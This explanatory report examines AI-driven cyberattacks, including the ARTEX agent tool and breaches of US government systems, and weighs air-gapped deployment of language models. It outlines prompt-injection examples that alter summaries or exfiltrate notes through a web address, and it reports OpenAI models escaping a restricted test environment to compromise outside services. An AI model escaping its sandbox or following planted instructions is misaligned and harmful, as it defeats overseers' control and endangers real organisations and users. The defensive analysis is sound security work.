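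An air gap would have kept out every remote attacker described here, but most of these operators needed much less. A firewall that admits only the office network or a VPN would have hidden their servers from search engines like FOFA and from attackers looking for open dashboards. A LiteLLM gateway can't be fully offline if it has to send requests to hosted models, but it doesn't need to accept requests from strangers. The employer with its own hiring model can make a first check in a minute by trying the server's public address from a phone on a mobile network, to see whether strangers can use the model without a password.

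## The breaches of US government systems in November 2026

The US government keeps classified information on networks separate from the internet, but does much of its other work on systems that outsiders can reach. In November 2026 journalists reported break-ins at two of these reachable systems, one that helps spy agencies analyse public information and one that hosts the Air Force's applications. People familiar with the incidents said that neither break-in affected classified systems. This case is the closest to a side-by-side comparison of connected and isolated systems under one owner, but almost all the public information about it comes from anonymous sources.

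### The spy agencies' open-source system

The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that intruders got into a system that searches public, unclassified material for intelligence. The breach affected the CIA; the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images.

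The article does not name the system or mention whether it uses a trained model, as the CIA's OSIRIS platform does. If it uses one, it is an AI decision tool. Even without one, it has a similar role, because it helps determine what analysts read, and agencies can combine its results with secret sources when they make a judgment.

Nobody has said publicly what the intruders took or what flaw let them in. Much of the material in such systems is public, but agencies also buy data from commercial vendors, and these data sets can be very revealing when combined. A record of analysts' searches could be even more valuable, since it would show what the agencies wanted to know. There is no report that the intruders saw any searches or altered what analysts read.

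One of the people familiar with the breach said the agencies had resolved it. An ODNI official said only that the breach had not disrupted critical capabilities, which doesn't rule out theft.

### Cloud One and its control plane

Three days later, Reuters revealed a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. According to the report, published in The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), the Air Force started Cloud One in 2017 as a single home for its software. The platform combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

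Many of its applications handle pay, personnel records or maintenance, but others are closer to combat. One merges air defence radar and other data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations around the world.

Cloud One is a platform, not a decision tool, though officers may well act on information from some of its applications. Reuters does not say whether any of those applications uses a trained model. The breach is therefore evidence about cloud hosting in general, but it matters for cloud-hosted AI tools because they depend on the same kind of platform and administrative layer.

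One of Reuters' sources said the intruders had used a software flaw to reach that layer, the control plane. Cloud platform administrators typically use it to create and delete machines, grant permissions, copy stored data and choose which activity to log.

An intruder with the same powers would not need to log in to any application. On a hosted hiring tool, they could copy a backup of the résumé database, replace the program that ranks applicants with an altered one and turn off the logs that would have recorded the change. On a platform with scores of applications, they might be able to do this to all of them. What they could do would depend on the permissions they gained, since some administrative accounts can view settings but not change them.

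Reuters' source compared Cloud One's control plane to a universal remote. In theory, the source said, intruders could use it to check whether military aircraft were working or where spare parts were going. Both involve reading data, and the source did not say whether the intruders could also have changed anything. Deutscher (2026), in *Hackers reportedly breach key US Air Force cloud platform*, points out that it is unclear whether the flaw was in the Air Force's own software or in a commercial product, in which case other organisations that use the product may be vulnerable too.

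### Two accounts of the damage

A day after Reuters, the Associated Press published a much calmer account, which appeared as Newsday's *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026):

| | Reuters, in The Straits Times | Associated Press, in Newsday |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Five unnamed people | One unnamed person |
| Timing | Air Force found the breach in the past month or so | Intruders got in early in 2026 |
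| Severity | Could endanger a "vast swathe" of tactical, personnel and logistics data | A "minor nuisance" that affected no mission-critical or classified systems |
| State of the response | Cyber Command called in, migration paused, updates blocked | Threat mitigated, White House councils still investigating |

Both accounts may be true because, as with Lilli, one describes what intruders could have reached and the other what they are known to have done. The Associated Press's source did not define "mission-critical", but it would be odd if the term excluded air defence and munitions tracking. If it includes them, "no impact" probably means that the intruders left those applications alone, not that they couldn't have reached them.

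Reuters' account is better evidence of the problem's scale because it has more sources and they describe specific disruption. The Air Force had long made it a priority to move back-office applications to Cloud One, but it stopped doing so, and some users lost their administrator rights. Officials might take the same steps after a minor intrusion while they worked out how far it had gone, so the disruption is only weak evidence of serious harm. Reuters could not establish whether anyone stole data.

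The block on updates prevented Air Force staff from applying fixes to applications on Cloud One just as a new batch of serious flaws became public. Shared hosting usually speeds up patching, but here one break-in delayed fixes for applications across the platform.

If the timing in both reports is correct, the intruders may have had access for six months or more before anyone noticed. In 2023 Cloud One's managers claimed a "100% success rate" against attempts to penetrate the platform, but they could count only the attempts they had detected.

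### ARTEX

Officials suspect that the intruders who broke into the spy agencies' system used ARTEX, a free program that automates hacking. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 for penetration testing. It is the same general kind of tool as the agent CodeWall used against Lilli, but anyone could download it.

ARTEX contains no AI model, so its user connects it to an outside one and describes a goal in words. A team of AI agents then surveys the target, tries to break in and writes up the results. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that attackers most often connect it to cheap, capable Chinese models with few visible safeguards. The FBI found that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

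Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes one way attackers used the tool. A program that works with a company's cloud data often has its own password, called an application secret, so it can sign in without a person. Developers sometimes publish these secrets by mistake when they share code on GitHub. The attackers' agents searched GitHub for exposed secrets and used them to act inside the victims' cloud accounts with whatever permissions the programs had.

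*FBI warns AI can carry out cyberattacks in hours* (Okeke, 2026) reports that in one case an agent took five minutes to get from that search to stealing data from a company's Key Vault, Azure's password store. In another campaign, ARTEX made more than 151,000 failed login attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute.

Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, quotes Joe Lin, who runs a US company that builds offensive hacking tools, as saying that ARTEX is fast but its users give up stealth and depth. ARTEX typically tries known flaws that the victim has not patched. The FBI says ARTEX is good at finding systems that get little attention from security staff, such as supplier portals and old services.

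The engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and took the code off GitHub on 8 October, but copies had already spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the engineer removed the code. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not think AI tools have given attackers new abilities. In late November it said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers have instead gained speed, scale and lower costs.

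### How firm the attribution to China is

When the New York Times first reported the spy agencies' breach on 24 November, investigators did not know who was responsible. Two people said that early signs, including the use of ARTEX, suggested China. By 4 December, officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into the system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), which summarizes a later Times article. Constantin's summary also says that officials had become more confident, and that the same kind of hackers probably attacked the FBI's national crime database and the Agriculture Department.

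The use of ARTEX is weak evidence of who was responsible. A Chinese engineer wrote it, and Microsoft has said that Chinese state-aligned groups use it, but criminals use it too. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the FBI's alert, describes profit-motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Officials presumably have better evidence, but they have not published it. "Affiliated with China" could cover contractors as well as government employees. Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

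Reuters could not identify the hackers who breached Cloud One. If they got in early in 2026, as the Associated Press reported, they cannot have used the public version of ARTEX to get in, because it did not exist until the summer. The reports on the breach also do not link it to ARTEX.

### A hardened test network for $168

ARTEX works with whichever model its user chooses, so its power depends on how capable that model is. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, describes a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Institute had built easier test networks with a deliberate way in, but it planted none in Zero Energy. It planned the network's defences around likely attacks and had the security design reviewed.

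GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Institute reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network as recently as April.

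Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- The Institute turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- Nobody was watching the network or trying to stop the intruder.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the Institute had intended.

The safeguards would stop many attackers who use the public version. OpenAI reports that in tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. Attackers can also use models with their safeguards removed, although the Institute has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

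The absence of defenders may matter more. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. So the model had improved at breaking in but not much at hiding. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with the Institute's result, but the two evaluators may define "hardened" differently.

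The test is strong evidence that a leading model can get through a well-designed network on its own when nobody interferes, but much weaker evidence that it could do so against an alert security team.

### What cheap attacks mean for reachable systems

An attacker who wants money has reason to try a break-in when

*p* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is the value of what they could take and *c* is the cost of trying. Suppose a human team charges $20,000 for an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success. The target has to be worth more than $200,000. If an AI agent has the same chance for $168, any target worth more than $1,680 will do. For the price of the human team, the attacker could try 119 targets and expect to get into about 12.

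Real attacks cost more than $168, which covers only the use of the model and not the servers, the stolen accounts or the people in charge. According to ThreatRoundup, the FBI says people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. But some attackers pay even less for their models. Greig reports that Amazon found groups that used ARTEX to steal keys for AI services, then used those keys to run the search for more.

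When attacks take less effort, the risk rises most for systems that were safe only because nobody had bothered to attack them. An automated agent would probably have tried the password on McHire's forgotten test account within minutes of finding the login page. In early November, NCSC chief Richard Horne attributed the growing risk to old flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

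Defenders can use AI too, and software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that a defender's agent could bring down the system it is meant to protect, a risk that may not matter to an attacker. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) sums up the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy test as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. The Air Force could not follow the advice on patches because updates to Cloud One were blocked.

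An air gap removes most of the advantage an attacker gains from speed. AI could make the malware much less work to write, but the attacker would still have to wait for someone to carry a drive across the gap, as GoldenJackal did. They might try to avoid the wait by sending a small model in with the malware to choose its next steps. An offline AI tool might even have the hardware to run one. None of the attacks on isolated networks described earlier worked this way.

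As networked systems become easier to attack, an air gap probably offers more relative protection, even if it is no harder to cross than before.

### What the classified networks can and can't prove

The November breaches seem to confirm this, since intruders got into the reachable systems and apparently not into the classified ones. But the evidence that the classified systems escaped is weak. For the spy agencies' system, it comes from the unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times and one more in DiMolfetta (2026), *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*. For Cloud One, it comes from the person who called the breach a minor nuisance. Some of these sources may be the same person, and officials have reasons to reassure the public and to keep quiet about a breach of a classified network.

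They may also not know yet. The Air Force may have missed the intruders in Cloud One for months, and Japan's army took eleven months to notice that its USB drives were infected.

A rough calculation shows how little the statements add. Suppose someone is already 90% sure that no intruder reached the classified networks. If that is true, officials will certainly say so. Suppose they would also say so in 60% of the cases where an intruder had got in, either because they had not noticed or because they would not admit it. Hearing the statement then raises the person's confidence to

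0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 94%

The 90% and the 60% are invented, but the increase will be small whenever officials would probably make the same statement either way.

Even if the officials are right, isolation may not be the only thing that protected the classified networks, which differ from Cloud One in other ways. Their users have security clearances and work in guarded buildings, and the agencies probably monitor the networks more closely and allow fewer programs on them. An internet-connected system with the same staff and rules would also be safer than most. Separating these effects would require comparing two networks that differ only in their connections, and the government doesn't run such a pair for the public to inspect.

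It is also unclear whether anyone tried to get into the classified networks during these attacks. ARTEX cannot send a login attempt to a machine it has no route to, so the attackers may have gone after only what they could reach. If so, that counts in favour of isolation, which is partly meant to discourage attempts. But it doesn't show how the same networks would fare against a state willing to plan for months, as Stuxnet's makers did. The worm Agent.btz has already got into one classified US military network.

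Isolation also does not prevent ordinary failures. In the week before the spy agencies' breach became public, the National Security Agency's internal classified network was down for days, and officials said a cyberattack was not the cause.

The way the attacks work is therefore a better argument that isolation helped than the officials' assurances. ARTEX needs to send requests to its target and read the replies, and an air gap blocks both. An offline version of the spy agencies' system would have stopped such an attack from the internet. The agencies could have gathered public material on connected machines and passed it through a data diode, which would only let data in, to an isolated network where analysts would search it. An intruder on the connected machines would have found the collected material, but not the analysts' searches or their judgments.

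Cloud One would be harder to take offline, because people at hundreds of bases need its applications every day. The Air Force could run the applications on a private network with its own lines between bases, as it does for classified work. But it would have to guard every terminal on that network and would lose the commercial cloud services that Cloud One was built to use.

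## Running current AI models on isolated networks

Organisations that kept their work off the internet once could not use the leading commercial language models, which ran only on their makers' internet-connected servers. That began to change in May 2024, when Microsoft switched on a model for US intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection. Several suppliers now sell similar systems, but they don't all mean the same thing by "air-gapped".

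### From one isolated GPT-4 to several suppliers

Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reports that Microsoft spent 18 months on an offline AI system for intelligence agencies, including an overhaul of a supercomputer in Iowa. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. The system used GPT-4, and about 10,000 people could theoretically access it. When Microsoft announced it, the agencies still had to test and accredit it.

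The model was static, meaning it could read files but did not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft technology chief behind the service, said the government did not want a model that learned from users' questions and then somehow revealed that information.

Microsoft's model ran on a government cloud, while Google offered to run its Gemini models in the customer's own building, on Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) air-gapped. Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that the product already had authorization for US Secret and Top Secret work. Gemini became generally available there on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google named three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early customers.

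This arrangement puts Google's model weights in customers' server rooms, where a customer might try to copy them. That may be one reason an Nvidia executive quoted by Shirodkar mentions confidential computing, which can hide a model from the machine's owner as well as from intruders.

More suppliers followed in the summer of 2026. Palantir and Nvidia launched a system that runs Nvidia's open models on isolated government machines (Mitchell (2026), *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*). Agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Amazon opened a cloud for companies that do classified work (Konkel (2026), *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). In July, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defense contractor Leidos announced an AI cloud for US intelligence and defense (Constantin (2026), *CoreWeave &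 Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

The Pentagon already uses commercial models on its classified systems. By September 2026, after a dispute over limits on how the military could use Anthropic's models, it had moved about 90% of that work from them to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said relying on a single model had been a mistake because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

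### What each supplier means by "air-gapped"

The suppliers' descriptions are looser than Shirey's definition, which allows no physical connection at all:

| Service | How its supplier or a news report describes the isolation | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-4 service | Off the internet, on a network only the US government can use | Links to other government networks |
| Google's GDC air-gapped | Needs no connection to Google or the internet | Whether the customer adds a connection |
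| Palantir with Nvidia's models | Separate from "unsecured networks" | Links to other secured networks |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | Inside data centres accredited for handling secret intelligence | Any network link, since the description concerns the building |

Microsoft's service is closer to an isolated network than to a strict air gap. That isolation may well keep out an attacker on the internet. But if another government network connects to the service, an intruder on that network may have a way in.

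Google gives the most detail. Google Cloud's datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes the product as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The product has its own control plane on site, and the customer or a partner company can run it, according to Google Cloud's *Documentación de Google Distributed Cloud con air gap*. Neither needs a connection to Google to create machines or manage accounts. An intruder in Google's public cloud therefore could not reach the customer's résumés through Google's control plane, whereas someone who broke into a hosted platform's control plane might.

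However, a system that needs no outside connection can still have one. The same datasheet lists e-mail and text message alerts, and an option to send logs to an external monitoring system. The e-mails and logs are harmless if the mail server and monitoring system are also inside the isolated network, but a text message to an engineer's ordinary phone would need an outside connection.

Government-only tools are not necessarily isolated either. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's widely used AI platform, offers special versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Both have Impact Level 5 accreditation, which covers sensitive but unclassified information (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). The Pentagon approved OpenAI's version after months of security testing, but only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

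### The Lincoln Laboratory's case for isolation

The fullest argument for air-gapped AI comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the US military. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, argue that organisations with sensitive work should run models on isolated networks. They have four main complaints about hosted models:

- The provider can see everything its customers ask. Viggh and Tsagaratos cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT.
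- Attackers can use prompt injection to compromise sensitive information.
- Hidden biases in a model could influence reports or executives' decisions.
- Data protection laws, such as the European Union's GDPR, make it risky to hand decision tools to foreign companies.

The first complaint, that questions leave the organisation, is sound, and isolation resolves it completely. A connected server that the organisation owns would also resolve it, provided the model runs there. The same is true of the legal complaint, which depends on where the data is stored and who controls it. Both complaints support self-hosting, which does not require cutting the internet connection.

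Prompt injection is harder to assess because isolation blocks only some of its effects. Suppose an analyst's isolated tool summarises 500 foreign news reports, and one contains a hidden instruction to describe a certain port as inactive. The instruction reaches the model just as it would on a hosted tool, and the summary may be wrong in the same way. If the instruction were instead to put the analyst's private notes into a web address and open it, a connected tool with web access could send the notes to the attacker, but the isolated tool could not reach the address.

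An air gap therefore prevents the immediate theft but not the altered answer. The notes can still be stolen later if the model puts them somewhere in the summary and a colleague carries that summary to a connected network. Someone would still have to review outgoing documents, as the Yellow Book required, and check them for hidden text as well as classified words.

Isolating a model does not remove its hidden biases. A model that underrates applicants from certain schools will still do so offline, because its weights are the same. Isolation can make such a flaw easier to study, since nobody outside can replace the model between tests, but the owner still has to do the testing.

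Viggh and Tsagaratos concentrate on dangers from the provider and outside attackers, but some of the most serious dangers to an isolated tool come from insiders. With a language model that can search a whole archive, a dishonest employee doesn't need to know where to look. Google's search tool for GDC limits this risk by checking each user's permissions before showing results. The check can't help if the agency has trained secrets into the model itself, as Palantir's customers can with their own data. Any user of that model might be able to extract facts they aren't allowed to see, and anyone who copied the weights might get the secrets too. Microsoft's static model avoided this problem, but it could use secret material only when someone supplied the relevant files.

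| Danger | Own server, connected | Own server, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reads the questions | Removed | Removed |
| Stranger attacks over the internet | Remains | Removed |
| Hidden instruction sends data out | Remains | Mostly removed |
| Hidden instruction changes an answer | Remains | Remains |
| Biased or flawed model | Remains | Remains |
| Insider misuses access | Remains | Remains |

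An air gap makes a difference in only two rows of the table, which is a narrower case than Viggh and Tsagaratos's abstract suggests, but those two rows are important. The attacks on McHire, Lilli and Azure all came over the internet. Viggh and Tsagaratos had funding from the Air Force's AI programme, and for an organisation with secrets that foreign states want, closing those two routes may justify the whole cost of an air gap, though a restaurant chain would benefit less.

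### How an update gets in

That cost comes mostly from maintenance, because staff have to carry every update in by hand. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* gives the procedure for a small air-gapped GDC appliance. An agency that wanted to install security fixes and a new model could build on it like this:

1. **Download.** On a connected computer, staff fetch the update and a digital signature. To make the signature, Google computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Staff use Google's public key to check that the file came from Google and that nobody has changed it.
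2. **Scan.** Google's instructions include no malware scan, so the agency would have to add one. The package does include a list of the software components inside it, which staff can compare with lists of known flaws.
3. **Transfer.** Staff copy the update to a USB drive, carry it to a machine in the isolated environment and check the signature again. The second check should catch any change to the files on the connected computer or the drive.
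4. **Test.** Google's upgrade command checks the machine and its storage before it installs anything. Those checks are no guide to whether a new model gives good answers. The agency should first run the model on a spare machine, with a fixed set of questions and some documents that contain planted instructions, and compare its answers with the old model's.
5. **Install.** The command updates the software, the operating systems, the network switch and the storage in sequence, and waits for each to finish before starting the next.

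The signature is the most important safeguard here, but it proves only who signed the file. If criminals slipped malware into the software before Google signed it, the check would pass. Stuxnet's makers got past a similar check with stolen certificates.

The public key used to verify updates also needs protection. If staff bring it in on the same drive as the update, someone who tampered with the drive could replace both, and the forged update would pass the check. Staff should keep a trusted copy of the key inside the isolated network.

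For the larger version of GDC, Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* recommends verifying the download with a checksum, an unsigned value computed from the file's contents. A checksum reliably detects a damaged copy, but anyone can compute a new one for a replacement file. Staff can therefore detect a deliberate replacement only if they get the correct checksum from somewhere the attacker can't change.

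### Late fixes and older models

Even the newest update can contain old software. Google's release notes from 2024 give version numbers for the operating system in each release, and these appear to be dates:

| GDC release | Date in the operating system's version number | Age at release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2024 | 12 February | 25 days |
| 10 May 2024 | 2 April | 38 days |
| 10 June 2024 | 15 May | 26 days |

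The figures come from Google Cloud's 2024 notes for the March, May and June releases (the June notes are titled *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.9.14 release notes*). A fix that came out on 3 April would have just missed the May release. Unless Google issued it separately, customers would have received it 68 days later, on 10 June, and would then have had to carry it into the isolated network and install it. The May release also fixed a flaw with a catalogue number from 2022.

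These are only three releases, and Google may be faster now, but the delays are far longer than the hours within which the NCSC advises installing patches. Delays matter less on an isolated network, at least until an infected drive or a dishonest employee gets inside.

Manual updates also create new ways to make mistakes. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.15.3 hotfixes* warns customers upgrading from a certain older version to load all the available fixes first, because otherwise the upgrade can replace the operating system with an older one. An isolated system can't download a missing fix itself, so someone has to notice that the fix is missing.

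Models may be out of date for the same reasons. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reports that Google planned to offer Gemini 2.5 Pro for isolated sites in 2025. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) scheduled that model's retirement from its public cloud for 16 October. Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models*, a list for the air-gapped product, does not give the Gemini version, so outsiders can't easily tell how far behind these customers are. An isolated customer might be able to keep a retired model, which is useful if the tool depends on it, but the model will become more outdated each month.

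A rich customer can shorten this delay. Michael said that military users of Maven, a Palantir system that runs on the Pentagon's networks, had already seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better than Anthropic's model. He was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so his account is not neutral. An ordinary employer with one offline hiring tool could not expect several AI companies to compete to update it.

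One official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil had no API and did not let the official build agents. Because GenAI.mil is the unclassified platform, some of the lost productivity evidently comes from government rules and unfinished software, and would remain without air gaps.

The last drawback of an isolated network is that nobody outside monitors it for attacks. Google's datasheet lists local logs, alerts and a service that looks for intruders in network traffic, but the customer's own staff have to read the alerts, and a scanner that looks for known flaws needs regular deliveries of new signatures. Equinor's discovery of the Azure attack led to a fix for every customer, but if one isolated site finds an intruder, the others learn of it only if someone tells them.

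### Model files that can run programs

Some models that staff carry into an isolated AI system come with programs, though staff may think of a model as data. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched five public model libraries for *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* and found about 45,000 repositories (folders holding a model and its supporting files) with custom code that can run when someone loads the model. Hugging Face had 36,697 of these, or 1.74% of its repositories.

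The code usually has a legitimate purpose. A model's weights are only numbers, and the computer needs instructions for combining them. Standard software already contains instructions for common designs, but a new design may need its own. The user has to allow this code to run, typically by setting *trust_remote_code* to "true". It then runs with the same powers as any other program the user starts, so it could read or change files. People who want the newest models are probably the most likely to need this option, because standard software may not support those designs yet.

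The file that holds a model's weights can be a separate danger. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as data. Opening a malicious pickle file can start a program, and attackers have used such files to steal credentials. A safer format called Safetensors stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so the file contains no commands for software to run.

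Safetensors files can't run code when they are loaded, as pickle files can, but the format doesn't protect against a model's custom code, which sits in separate Python files. An employer could download a model in the safe format, turn on *trust_remote_code* as the setup instructions require, and still run a program written by a stranger.

Scanning may not catch problems in the code that runs while a model loads. Siddiq and colleagues tried four security tools that Hugging Face uses, including PickleScan and the antivirus program ClamAV. None flagged anything in that code, because these tools mainly examine model files. A clean result from them is therefore weak evidence that a repository is safe.

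Bandit, one of the tools that did examine the code, flagged at least one weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its findings were minor programming habits. Such weaknesses are also not malware, so the 45,000 repositories are best understood as places where an attacker could hide a malicious program.

An air gap stops a malicious program from sending files out over a network, but the program can still run. Siddiq and colleagues point out that once a computer has stored a poisoned copy of a model, the payload can run each time the computer loads it, even without a network. On an offline hiring tool, the payload could change the rankings unnoticed or wait to copy files onto a drive that someone will carry out of the room.

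The simplest protection is to accept only models that use Safetensors and need no custom code. Most public models meet both conditions, though the one the agency wants may not. If the agency needs a model with custom code, a programmer should read the code and approve that exact version. Staff can then load the model on a spare machine that holds no real data before loading it on any machine with access to the archive.

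### Checking that the network is really isolated

None of these precautions helps much if the network has a connection that its owner doesn't know about. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated tests of its models to the internet. The people running such a test may reasonably let a model attack everything it can reach, because they believe it can reach only imitation systems, so one wrong setting can make real organisations targets.

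The same summer, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a restricted test environment and compromised Hugging Face and other outside services. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security experts who want air-gapped tests in response. Harpreet Sidhu, head of cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, said that "you need true air gap so that these agents can't jump". Andrew Scott, of the security company Todyl, agreed developers should "definitely" consider air-gapping.

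Both advocates of testing models on isolated networks work for companies that sell security services, but their argument is a good one for tests of hacking ability. A simulated company network doesn't need the internet, and developers can copy in any software the test requires. Isolation is less practical for tests of how a model uses live websites, because nobody can reproduce those completely.

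The two incidents also show why physical separation is easier to trust than a setting. A firewall may have hundreds of rules, and one mistaken edit can open a route without any visible change to the equipment. Connecting a network that has no cable or radio link to the outside requires added hardware, which an inspector can look for. People do still add such hardware, as the Pentagon found with its "back door" links.

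An owner can test for hidden routes by trying to contact an outside server from every machine on the network. Any reply proves that the network isn't isolated, but a lack of replies doesn't prove that it is. A route may be open for only one kind of traffic or at certain times, so the test has to cover many kinds of traffic. Recording every attempt to reach an outside address also helps, since an isolated network should have few reasons to make one. The owner can also compare the building's cables and wireless devices with an approved list.

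In *Air-Gapped*, a sponsored paper for the security training company SANS, Nguyen (2026) writes that modern designs treat isolation as "a control objective rather than a fixed condition". This view is useful for maintenance, because a network that passed inspection in January may have a new connection by June. Using "air-gapped" in this sense is risky, though, because a supplier could apply the term to a connected system that only aims to be isolated. A buyer should ask which physical connections exist and who last checked them.

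Staff should repeat the connection tests after updates. Google's upgrade command changes the operating systems and the network switch, and either could end up with a different setting. Once the command reports that the upgrade succeeded, staff should run the tests before they let anyone load real data.
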